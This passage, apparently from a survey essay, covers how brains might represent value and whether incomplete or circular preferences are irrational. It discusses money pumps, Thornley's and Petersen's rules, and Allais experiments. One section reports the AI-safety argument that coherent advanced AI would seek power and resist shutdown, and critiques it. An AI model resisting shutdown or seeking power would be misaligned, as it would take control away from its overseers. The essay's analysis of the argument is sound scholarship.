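Divisive normalisation offers another explanation. Neurons can fire only so fast, and sensory systems cope with this by adjusting to their surroundings, so that a dim light produces a weaker response next to a bright one. Kenway Louie, Mel Khaw and Paul Glimcher applied the idea to value in 2013. In a common version of their rule, the firing rate for option i is

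Rᵢ = K × Vᵢ / (σ + w₁V₁ + … + wₙVₙ),

where Vᵢ is the option's own value, the sum covers every option present, K sets the maximum rate, and σ and the weights w are constants.

Suppose K is 100, σ is 2 and every weight is 1. Option A is worth 10 and option B is worth 8. The chooser takes the option with the higher firing rate, but noise with a standard deviation of 10 affects the difference between the two rates. The table shows what happens when she also sees a third option that she can't choose.

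| Value of the third option | Rate for A | Rate for B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No third option | 50 | 40 | 84% |
| 5 | 40 | 32 | 79% |
| 20 | 25 | 20 | 69% |

The third option shrinks the gap between A and B, so noise reverses the choice more often. *Rationalizing Context-Dependent Preferences* (Webb, Glimcher and Louie, 2013) derives the general prediction that a menu's size and composition can make choices more random and the best option less likely to be chosen.

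The rule also produces firing like that in Tremblay and Schultz's experiment. If B were next to an option worth 2 instead of A, the firing rate for B would rise from 40 to about 67. The underlying value of B is 8 in both cases, so firing that depends on the other options is compatible with a common currency. But the rule doesn't explain where the brain gets the 8, which is what Hayden and Niv want to know.

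With equal weights, the rule can't explain the attraction effect, in which a decoy helps one option at the expense of another. The rule divides the values of A and B by the same number, so a third option can push the choice closer to fifty-fifty but can't make B the favourite.

The evidence for the rule is mixed. *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* describes reports that people choose the better of two options less often as the value of a third rises. But *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making* notes that researchers disagree about whether a third option makes choices worse or better. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* reports normalised signals that depend on whether people are free to choose, but *The functional form of value normalization in human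 reinforcement learning* finds that the rule fits poorly when people learn values from experience, and calls the evidence for it in the brain's main valuation areas scant.

### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

Hayden and Niv also need to explain how an animal could choose well without values. One of their answers is the actor-critic model from reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn from rewards. The critic predicts how much reward to expect in a situation, averaged over the actions the animal tends to take there. The actor stores the animal's tendency to take each action, and adjusts that tendency when the reward is better or worse than the critic predicted.

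Suppose four levers deliver 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, and the critic expects 2. If the animal presses the third lever, it gets one drop more than expected, and the actor becomes more likely to press that lever again. The first lever gives one drop less than expected, so the actor becomes less likely to press it. As the animal improves, the critic's prediction rises towards 3, and the second lever also gives less than expected. Eventually the animal may press the third lever every time. Its tendencies to press the four levers could then be 0, 0, 1 and 0, which don't show whether the second lever is better than the first or whether the fourth is as good as the third.

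Some human errors fit this account. In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. When later asked to choose between the worse winning option and the better losing one, they tended to pick the losing one, which had been the better option in its pair, even though any chance of winning is better than a chance of losing. But people would also make this mistake if they stored each option's value relative to its original pair.

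The actor-critic model shows that an animal can choose without a stored value for each option, but the animal still needs a common currency to compare unlike rewards while it is learning. If two levers gave food and the other two gave water, the critic would need to measure both on one scale to tell whether a reward was better than expected. Hayden and Niv concede that reinforcement learning presupposes a common currency in this sense, though they add that the numbers needn't be consistent or transitive.

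### Stimulating and switching off the orbitofrontal cortex

Researchers who believe in value signals can answer the objection that recordings show only correlation by interfering with the cells. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, Ballesta and colleagues (2020) stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex electrically. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites their results as evidence that offer values in this region causally affect choices. When Kuwabara and colleagues switched off part of the same region in mice, the exchange rate between juices shifted erratically and choices became more variable.

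Other experiments, such as those in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, found no such effect. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between outcomes whose value they have experienced directly. They think it represents the structure of a task, which an animal can use to predict many things, including value. According to *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, value signals also exist in the medial prefrontal cortex, striatum and thalamus, and interfering with any of these regions also changes choices.

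These results make it likely that the orbitofrontal cortex contributes to many choices, but they are weaker evidence about how it does so. Disrupting a code for preferences or for the identity of each juice would also alter choices. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) cites work showing that the value cells are sufficient to generate value-based decisions. That makes the theory workable, but Hayden and Niv object that other mechanisms would be sufficient too.

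### Consistency after brain damage

If the orbitofrontal cortex held the brain's only value scale, people who had lost much of it might be expected to make circular choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. In earlier studies, people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, which includes the orbitofrontal cortex, did make more circular choices than healthy people. But participants made each choice only once, so the studies couldn't distinguish circular preferences from preferences that changed from moment to moment.

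In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) tested 13 people with ventromedial damage, ten with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 20 healthy people. Each person chose 15 times between every pair of five paintings, five brands of chocolate and five gambles. Yu and colleagues then applied the triangle inequality, which allows a person's ranking to change between choices.

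| Group | Tests | Significant violations |
|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial damage | 39 | 0 |
| Other frontal damage | 30 | 1 |
| Healthy | 60 | 5 |

The people with ventromedial damage were more erratic, however. In a model of their choices and response times, the noise parameter averaged 0.12, compared with 0.09 for healthy people and 0.07 for people with other frontal damage. In a separate set of choices that each person made once, 9.9% of their choices were cyclical, against 5.7% for healthy people. (The figure for other frontal damage was 9.1%, so this measure isn't specific to the ventromedial region.)

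Yu and colleagues conclude that the region keeps preferences stable but isn't necessary for transitivity. The second claim is less secure, because unsteady choosers pass the test more easily. Someone who tossed a coin every time would have an expected sum of 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, well below the limit of 1. A patient with circular preferences and very noisy choices could also have passed comfortably. The patient who came closest to failing had very orderly preferences, choosing gamble A over B every time, B over C 93% of the time and A over C 87% of the time, which gives a sum of 1.07.

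Still, many of the patients' choices were far from random. One patient chose the same painting over each of the other four at least 93% of the time. Evidently, a person with extensive damage to the supposed site of the common currency can still have a firm favourite. Yu and colleagues suggest that several regions compute value together, so the others can compensate when one is damaged. They also consider that the ventromedial region may help people repeat a preference reliably, perhaps by helping them remember what they chose before, rather than compute value. In that case, some of the consistency that economists measure would come from memory.

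### Hungry and thirsty mice

Juice experiments mostly offer a choice between drinks. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) studied the conflict between hunger and thirst. They deprived mice of both food and water, then held each mouse's head still in front of two spouts, one for water and one for salted liquid food. After a particular odour, the mouse could lick either spout, and its first lick determined which reward it got. Mice made hundreds of these choices in a session, until they were full.

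A mouse that weighed both needs at each moment would behave differently from a mouse that dealt with them one at a time. Suppose the first mouse's thirst starts at 100 and its hunger at 80, and each reward lowers the matching need by one. If it always responded to the greater need, it would drink 20 times and then alternate between food and water. If drinks took a while to quench thirst, it might alternate in longer runs, but the runs would be fairly regular.

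The real mice ate or drank in long runs of irregular length, then suddenly switched. A model in which mice had a constant chance of about 6% of switching at each choice fitted the runs well, which implies an average run of about 16 choices. An indifferent mouse that picked a spout at random each time would average two. Even when hunger and thirst were roughly equal, mice repeated their last choice more than 90% of the time. Mice that could run freely between food and water behaved similarly.

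Thirstier mice chose water more often, but a mouse's previous choice predicted its next one better than its hunger and thirst did. This comparison is somewhat biased towards the previous choice, because Richman and colleagues couldn't measure hunger and thirst directly. They estimated each from how much the mouse went on to eat or drink before it was full.

The researchers used light to activate thirst neurons for ten seconds at a time in mice that were only hungry. Under the same stimulation, a mouse sometimes switched to water and sometimes kept eating. When a mouse did switch, the effect could outlast the light by at least ten seconds.

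Richman and colleagues also recorded from hundreds of neurons at once, using four probes that passed through the cortex, striatum, thalamus, hypothalamus and midbrain. In the second before the odour appeared, about 20% of the neurons carried information about what the mouse would choose. The mouse didn't yet know when it would next be able to eat or drink, so this activity wasn't just preparation for a lick. The neurons' combined activity predicted the next choice accurately, but became unreliable just before the mouse switched between food and water.

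The researchers explain this with a model in which the state of the brain moves around like a ball on an uneven surface. The surface has a basin for food and another for water, and the hungrier the mouse is, the deeper the food basin. In one dimension, each small step of the model is roughly

new position = old position − a × slope + b × random push,

where a and b set the strength of the two influences. The slope tends to keep the ball in its current basin, while the random pushes occasionally knock it into the other one. When the odour appears, the mouse goes for whichever reward matches the ball's position. Eating makes the food basin shallower, so a switch to water becomes more likely but never happens at a fixed point.

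Richman and colleagues fitted the model to the mice's choices, so its match with the runs is only modest evidence for it. Its predictions about neurons are a better test. For example, activating the thirst neurons when no spouts were present only sometimes moved brain activity towards the pattern that preceded water choices, and the activity then drifted back slowly. The recordings covered only a small part of the brain, so an unrecorded region could control the switches, though the researchers found no sign of one.

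In this model, each need shapes its own basin, and hunger and thirst are compared only through how long the ball stays in each, not in a separate step. That is hard to reconcile with a mouse that calculates the better option afresh at every choice. A utility maximiser could also repeat the same choice many times in a row if switching carried a penalty, but it would then switch when the difference in needs reached a certain size, not at random.

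Under the model, offering a slightly larger drop of water in a small-improvement test would presumably deepen the water basin a little, but would rarely make the mouse switch to water during a run of eating. Slightly more food would rarely make it switch to food during a run of drinking. An experimenter who pooled these choices could conclude that the mouse had incomplete preferences between food and water, even though it was strongly inclined towards one of them at any given moment. Recording from the neurons just before each choice would reveal that inclination, which the choices alone would not.

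## Whether departures from the model are mistakes

Brain recordings can help explain why an agent departs from the utility model, but they don't show whether it would do better by conforming. The best-known argument for conforming is the money pump, in which a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, leaves it worse off. This is a good argument against circular preferences but much less convincing against incomplete ones, because an agent can avoid the loss without ranking the options it had left unranked.

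### The money pump against circular preferences

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much higher. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, because it carries more prestige for only slightly less money, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. A corrupt dean charges her $20 for each change of contract. After three changes she has her original offer back and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

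The argument assumes that she will pay at least a penny for a contract she prefers, and that her preferences stay the same. The adviser who always prefers the nearest meeting place could lose money to someone who traded with her on different days, but only because her ranking changed between trades.

If the academic knows the dean's whole scheme, she can avoid losing money by looking ahead. Suppose, for simplicity, that the dean charges only for the last change. She knows that if she holds the associate contract, she will pay $20 to get the full professorship back. Changing from assistant to associate would therefore leave her with the full professorship but $20 poorer. She prefers the assistant contract to that, so she keeps it and pays nothing.

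Gustafsson answers by changing the order of the offers. The dean now asks for the money first, and there are no further offers after one is accepted.

| Offer, made while she holds the full professorship | What she will get if she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep it for $20 | Associate | Pays the $20 |
| 2. Swap it for the associate contract | Assistant | Would swap |
| 3. Swap it for the assistant contract | Full | Would swap |

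She works backwards from the last offer. She would accept the third offer, so refusing the second would leave her with the assistant contract. She prefers the associate contract, so she would accept the second offer. Refusing the first would therefore leave her with the associate contract, and she prefers the full professorship even at a cost of $20. So she pays the dean $20, in effect to avoid being made offers she would accept, although she could have kept the professorship for nothing by refusing all three.

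To conclude from this loss that the preferences are irrational, Gustafsson adds that nobody should knowingly pay for what she could have kept for free. He also assumes that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force such a payment in even one possible situation, since a person's rationality shouldn't depend on whether she meets a corrupt dean. The argument therefore doesn't show that circular preferences cost people much in practice, and the small losses in most budget experiments don't count against it.

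The argument also applies only to outcomes that include everything the agent cares about. It doesn't apply to the forager that does best by eating A before B, B before C and C before A, because the forager ranks its whole plans consistently. It applies better to the man who bought his car's extras one at a time, because he cared only about the car and the money and ended up with a combination he liked less than the basic car.

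Some critics object that money-pump arguments prove too much, because they would also make it irrational to prefer more money to less. Suppose a person receives an endless series of offers, each of which adds a little to the money she has, but anyone who accepts them all has to give the money back and pay a penalty. If she takes every offer that adds money, she ends up with a loss. Gustafsson replies that she can foresee the penalty, so it can't be true that she ought to accept every offer. She misses a further gain wherever she stops, but he considers it irrational only to pay for what she could have kept, not to miss a gain.

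### Keeping to a plan

The academic could also decide at the start to refuse all three offers and stick to that decision. Gustafsson examines six versions of this reply and rejects them all. The difficulty comes at the third offer, when she holds the full professorship but prefers the assistant contract on offer.

If she refuses anyway, she acts against her preference. If making the plan has changed her preference, she escapes by giving up her circular ranking, which is the argument's recommendation. If the plan has made her unable to accept, she had a way of binding herself to refuse that the example didn't include, and the dean could have presented her with a version in which binding herself wasn't worthwhile.

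She might instead care about keeping to her plans, which would make the assistant contract less attractive if taking it meant breaking one. Gustafsson considers it irrational to care about a plan for its own sake, because her reasons for making the plan no longer apply by the third offer. This claim is the weakest part of his case. He concedes that it goes beyond a purely formal theory, which puts no limits on what people may care about. Many people care about keeping their resolutions, and on Ainslie's theory they have a reason to, since breaking one makes the next harder to trust.

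But this reply doesn't defend circular preferences. If the academic cares enough about her plan to refuse the third offer, she ranks being an assistant professor who broke her plan below being a full professor who kept it, so her preferences are no longer circular. Someone whose preferences stay circular even when the outcomes include everything that matters to her does seem to be making a mistake.

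### A pump that nobody has to enter

Incomplete preferences produce a different kind of money pump. Suppose the job-seeker with two utility functions, 2·pay + time and pay + 2·time, has an offer of job A, which pays 60 and leaves 20 free hours. Job A− is the same but pays 58, and job B pays 45 and leaves 35 free hours. She prefers A to A− but can't rank B against either.

Someone now lets her swap A for B, and then B for A−. She may accept both swaps, because she doesn't prefer A to B or B to A−. If she does, she ends up with A−, although she could have kept A.

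Yet she can refuse either swap without going against her preferences. She would keep A by refusing the first, or B by refusing the second. The academic, by contrast, preferred to pay the dean.

Gustafsson agrees that this pump doesn't force a loss. He argues that the job-seeker should refuse the first swap as a precaution, because it can't lead to anything she prefers to A and might lead to A−. But he then builds a longer pump that exploits this precaution. In the version below, the offers again stop as soon as she accepts one.

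| Offer, made while she holds A at 60 | What refusing could lead to | What a cautious person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A at 59 | A at 58, or B at 45 | Accepts |
| 2. A at 58 | B at 45 | Accepts or refuses |
| 3. B at 45 | A at 60, or B at 44 | Accepts |
| 4. B at 44 | A at 60 | Accepts or refuses |

At the last offer she can't rank the two jobs, so she might take B at 44. To avoid that risk, she would accept the earlier offer of B at 45. This means that at the second offer she would be choosing between A at 58 and B at 45. She can't rank those either, so she might take the pay cut to 58. To avoid that, she accepts the smaller pay cut, to 59, at the start. She gives up 1 thousand a year, although she could have kept A at 60 by refusing every offer.

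This money pump forces a loss only on someone who can't trust herself to choose sensibly between jobs she hasn't ranked. She accepts a small pay cut because she might otherwise accept a bigger one later, even though nothing would force her to.

### Rules for avoiding the loss

The economist Truman Bewley proposed in 1986 that people with incomplete preferences keep what they have unless a change is clearly better. His proposal concerned people who are unsure of the odds and consider several sets of probabilities. If his inertia rule is applied to several utility functions instead, the job-seeker swaps only when the new job scores higher on every function. She won't swap A for B, because B scores lower on 2·pay + time. Every swap she makes raises her score on both functions, so no series of swaps can leave her worse off than when she started.

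The rule has some odd consequences. Two people with the same values, one holding A and the other B, may both refuse to exchange because of where they started. Someone with two job offers and no current job has no status quo to keep. Inertia can also make people miss improvements. If the job-seeker could swap A for B and then B for A+, which pays 62, she would refuse the first swap and never reach A+. She can avoid this by looking ahead and treating the two swaps as one, from A to A+.

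Elliott Thornley proposes a rule that doesn't favour the status quo (EJT, *There are no coherence theorems*, 2023). An agent that has turned down an option never later chooses anything it likes less. The job-seeker may swap A for B, but she must then refuse A−, because she has turned down A.

The rule also stops the four-offer pump. By the last offer she has turned down B at 45, so she can't take B at 44. By the second she has turned down A at 59, so she can't take A at 58. Refusing the first offer will therefore leave her with A at 60 or B at 45. She prefers A at 60 to A at 59 and doesn't rank B at 45 below A at 59, so she has no reason to pay.

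Thornley shows that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it looks ahead. Suppose the agent turns down X only because it can later get Y, and it doesn't prefer X to Y. If it prefers a third option, Z, to Y, the rule must allow Z too. The rule would forbid Z only if the agent preferred X to Z, but then it would also prefer X to Y, which we have assumed it doesn't. An agent that doesn't know what offers are coming can still lose out, but the cause is its lack of information rather than its preferences.

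Gustafsson objects that past offers are a sunk cost, and that only the options that remain open should affect a choice. When the job-seeker chooses between B and A−, job A is gone, so Gustafsson doesn't see why having turned it down should matter.

That may show that she isn't obliged to follow Thornley's rule, but she can still choose to follow it. When she may take either job, she may use any tie-breaker she likes, even alphabetical order, and one that prevents losses is surely no worse. Gustafsson's argument implies that she should pay to avoid the later offers even if she is certain that she will follow the rule, which he admits looks puzzling. It is more natural to say that what she should do now depends on what she expects to do later, and that people can have reliable habits.

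### Whether advanced AI must maximise utility

Much of the recent debate about incompleteness comes from people who want to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. A common argument in AI safety relies on "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes pursue a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one way the agent cares about and worse in none. Proponents expect advanced systems to avoid dominated strategies, and conclude that these systems will maximise expected utility. They often add that such systems would probably seek power and resist being shut down.

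In *Summary: Will AI avoid exploitation?*, Harris identifies three claims needed to predict an AI's behaviour by treating it as a utility maximiser: that it will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what a maximiser will do. Incomplete preferences are a problem for the second claim.

Thornley argues that no coherence theorem of this kind exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows which preferences a utility function can represent, but does not address losses. Dutch book arguments show how a bettor could exploit someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability, but do not constrain preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

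Gustafsson's book comes closest to what the argument needs, but his money-pump argument for completeness relies on the disputed premise about past offers, and his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Anyone could turn his arguments into a theorem by listing the premises as assumptions, so the word "theorem" isn't worth arguing about. The important question is whether advanced systems would satisfy the premises, and nothing seems to prevent such a system from following Thornley's rule instead.

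### Committees of parts

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) suggests replacing the single utility maximiser with a committee. In his example, one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and the other wants mushrooms, each regardless of whether the other topping is there. Each can veto a change, so the committee will exchange a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, and a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both, but it won't switch between pepperoni and mushroom in either direction.

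This is Bewley's rule with one utility function for each member. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. He also suggests that human behaviour usually resembles the choices of such a committee. The mathematics doesn't establish this resemblance, because one person can weigh pay and free time in two ways without being made up of two parts. Many undecided people postpone the decision, toss a coin or choose differently the next day, instead of keeping what they have.

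Wentworth later changed his mind about the committee's stability. In *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), two friends choose a pizza together, and their utilities are as follows.

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David receive a few random offers to replace their current pizza, and accept only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they could gain by agreeing to give up those vetoes. They would then act on a single ranking of sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. Adding up their utilities gives the same order.

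If one of these changes came up much more often than the other, the deal could be unfair. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having each friend give up his veto only with a certain probability, chosen so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. For example, without a deal they might end up with mushroom 40% of the time, anchovy 20% and pepperoni 40%. A deal might reduce mushroom to 30% and raise pepperoni to 50%, which is better for both friends on average. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them.

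### Testing the case for a deal

Wentworth and Lorell point out several weaknesses in their own argument. The friends think ahead when they make the deal but then judge each offer as if no others would follow. If they always looked ahead, they might not need a deal. Suppose they could get from mushroom to pepperoni only by trading for anchovy first. They could approve both trades as one plan, just as the job-seeker can go from A to A+ by way of B, and still have no ranking of anchovy against the other two.

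The friends also have to agree about which offers are likely, or they may not find probabilities that suit them both. And each has to keep his side of the deal when it hurts him. Friends can sign a contract, but nobody can enforce a deal between parts of one mind. Ainslie's successive selves face the same difficulty. This objection matters less for an AI system, because a designer or a training process could remove the vetoes in advance.

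Another problem is that the deal improves the friends' overall odds but never produces a clear improvement on any single occasion. Even without it, they would accept pepperoni in place of mushroom whenever someone offered it. The deal can only change whether they end up with mushroom or anchovy, or with anchovy or pepperoni, and they have no joint ranking of either pair.

That is enough for two friends who each want a higher average utility. Whether one person who weighs pizzas in two ways must take the deal depends on a disputed principle. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that a person must prefer one gamble to another if it gives her the same chances of outcomes she prefers. That principle favours the deal, because the deal turns some of the chance of mushroom into a chance of pepperoni. Bales and colleagues defend a principle they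 call Competitiveness, which permits any option that is no worse than the alternatives however things turn out, and so would allow her to decline the deal.

Even if she accepts, the argument doesn't determine which complete ranking she should adopt, because the scale of each utility function is arbitrary. Multiplying David's utilities by ten before adding them to John's, for example, would put anchovy above pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the parts would have to bargain over this, and bargaining can fail.

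*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives a more formal reply. Petersen's agent takes the plans it now finds acceptable, rules out any that was worse than another of them at an earlier stage, and may pick any that remains. Petersen proves that such an agent never ends up with something worse than it could have had, provided its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. Versions of the result also cover uncertain outcomes.

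Petersen also considers whether following this rule would gradually turn incomplete preferences into complete ones. Suppose a mule can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule could just as well have set off towards the water. It has picked a plan without forming a preference. Petersen proves that for an agent that comes across options it had never considered, some options always stay unranked, however many choices it makes.

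These positions are closer than they look. Suppose an agent has a few utility functions, knows the odds of each offer and can randomise. By a standard result in economics, if no other policy is better on all its functions, its policy maximises some weighted sum of them. So an agent that avoids every dominated policy will act like a utility maximiser, as Wentworth and Lorell expect. But it could have adopted a policy with different weights, and a slightly better offer might not have changed its choice. By the small-improvement test, its preferences are still incomplete.

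### Lederman's coin toss

Incomplete preferences cause another problem, which doesn't depend on a series of trades. The job-seeker preferred a coin toss to job B, though she didn't prefer either of the jobs it could give her to B. This violates a principle called Negative Dominance. Lederman shows that someone with incomplete preferences may have to violate it if they follow the independence axiom and a modest assumption holds about how they value each good.

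Lederman's example is Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks. She could gain four matchsticks and lose two marbles, or gain four marbles and lose two matchsticks. She won't say whether she prefers her present collection to the result of either trade. Lederman offers her a coin toss to decide which trade she makes. Negative Dominance implies that she shouldn't prefer the toss to keeping what she has, because she doesn't prefer either result.

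Now suppose that when only one good is at stake, Mira cares just about the average. She is then indifferent between doing nothing and an even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks, and the same is true of marbles. Independence leads from there to a preference for the coin toss:

1. She is indifferent between doing nothing and rolling a four-sided die that gives her four matchsticks, takes four matchsticks, gives her four marbles or takes four marbles. The die only mixes two gambles that she considers as good as doing nothing.
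2. Lederman improves the die. When she loses four matchsticks she now also gains four marbles, and when she loses four marbles she also gains four matchsticks. She therefore prefers the improved die to doing nothing.
3. On two faces of the improved die she gains four marbles, and loses either four matchsticks or none. On average this is the same as gaining four marbles and losing two matchsticks. The other two faces similarly average out to four matchsticks gained and two marbles lost.
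4. By independence, the improved die is as good as the coin toss, so she prefers the coin toss to doing nothing.

The conflict doesn't depend on Mira caring only about averages, since *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves similar results under weaker assumptions. A complete ranking avoids the conflict, but someone who keeps Mira's incomplete preferences has to give up either independence or Negative Dominance.

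The multi-utility model keeps independence, so it implies that Mira should take the toss, as it did for the job-seeker. Lederman shows that one can instead keep Negative Dominance by restricting the use of averages to gambles whose prizes the person can rank. He isn't satisfied with either solution, because neither explains why such a plausible principle should fail.

He doesn't think the puzzle is strong evidence that rational people must have complete preferences. If neither collection is better for Mira, the two aren't exactly equally good, and she knows this, it is hard to see what reason anyone could give her to form a preference.

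### Showing people their own violations

One way to find out whether people regard their departures as mistakes is to point them out. Most of the experiments concern independence, and the best-known violation occurs in a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair just replaces an 89% chance of $1 million with an 89% chance of nothing in both options. Independence implies that this change shouldn't affect their preference.

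Gustafsson has a money pump for this too. Suppose someone holds the 10% chance of $5 million as a two-stage ticket. She has an 11% chance of reaching the second stage, where she has a 10 in 11 chance of winning. If she reaches it, someone will offer to swap her ticket for a certain $1 million, and suppose she would accept. Looking ahead, she sees that her ticket amounts to an 11% chance of $1 million, which she likes less than a 10% chance of $5 million. She would therefore pay a little in advance to prevent the offer.

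In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether arguments would persuade people to obey the independence axiom. They gave students Allais's problem and a similar one by Daniel Ellsberg, which involves unknown odds. Each student then read an argument against their choices and could choose again. Most students who had violated the axiom kept their original choices.

Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck found more support for the axioms in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow, and paid them in a way that rewarded honest answers. Most wanted to follow the rules, which included transitivity and independence. People then chose between lotteries, and often broke rules they had selected. When Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out a conflict, people could change their choices, drop the rule or leave both unchanged. They changed their choices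 more often than they dropped the rule.

The experiments' results may differ because people defend whichever they adopted first, their choice or the axiom. Slovic and Tversky's students had already made a choice when they were shown the axiom as an argument against it, while Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had already committed themselves to following the axiom. Some people may also have revised their choices because pointing out a conflict suggests that they ought to fix it.

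If someone endorses a rule, breaks it and then willingly changes her choice, she has good grounds for calling the original choice a mistake. But her revised choice may reflect a preference she formed during the experiment, rather than a hidden utility function she had all along. The rule doesn't determine which choice she should change, since she can repair a cycle of three choices by reversing any one of them, and Allais's pattern by changing her answer to either question.

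Endorsing a rule in the abstract doesn't prove that it is right. A rule can sound obvious until a person meets a case where it conflicts with something she cares about, such as the comfort of a guaranteed $1 million. If she then drops the rule, she may have learned something about her values. But her refusal to revise a choice that breaks the rule doesn't prove the rule wrong, since people can persist in errors.

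Neither experiment asked people whether they ought to rank every pair of options. Lederman mentions a test that would apply, based on the philosopher Alex Worsnip's view that attitudes are incoherent only if part of having them is being disposed to revise at least one when you see them all clearly. Bradley has suggested that completeness fails this test, because people who notice a gap in their preferences don't seem inclined to fill it. Lederman adds that someone who finds a contradiction in her beliefs can fix it by dropping one, but someone who hasn't ranked two jobs can only add a preference, and she may have no reason to.
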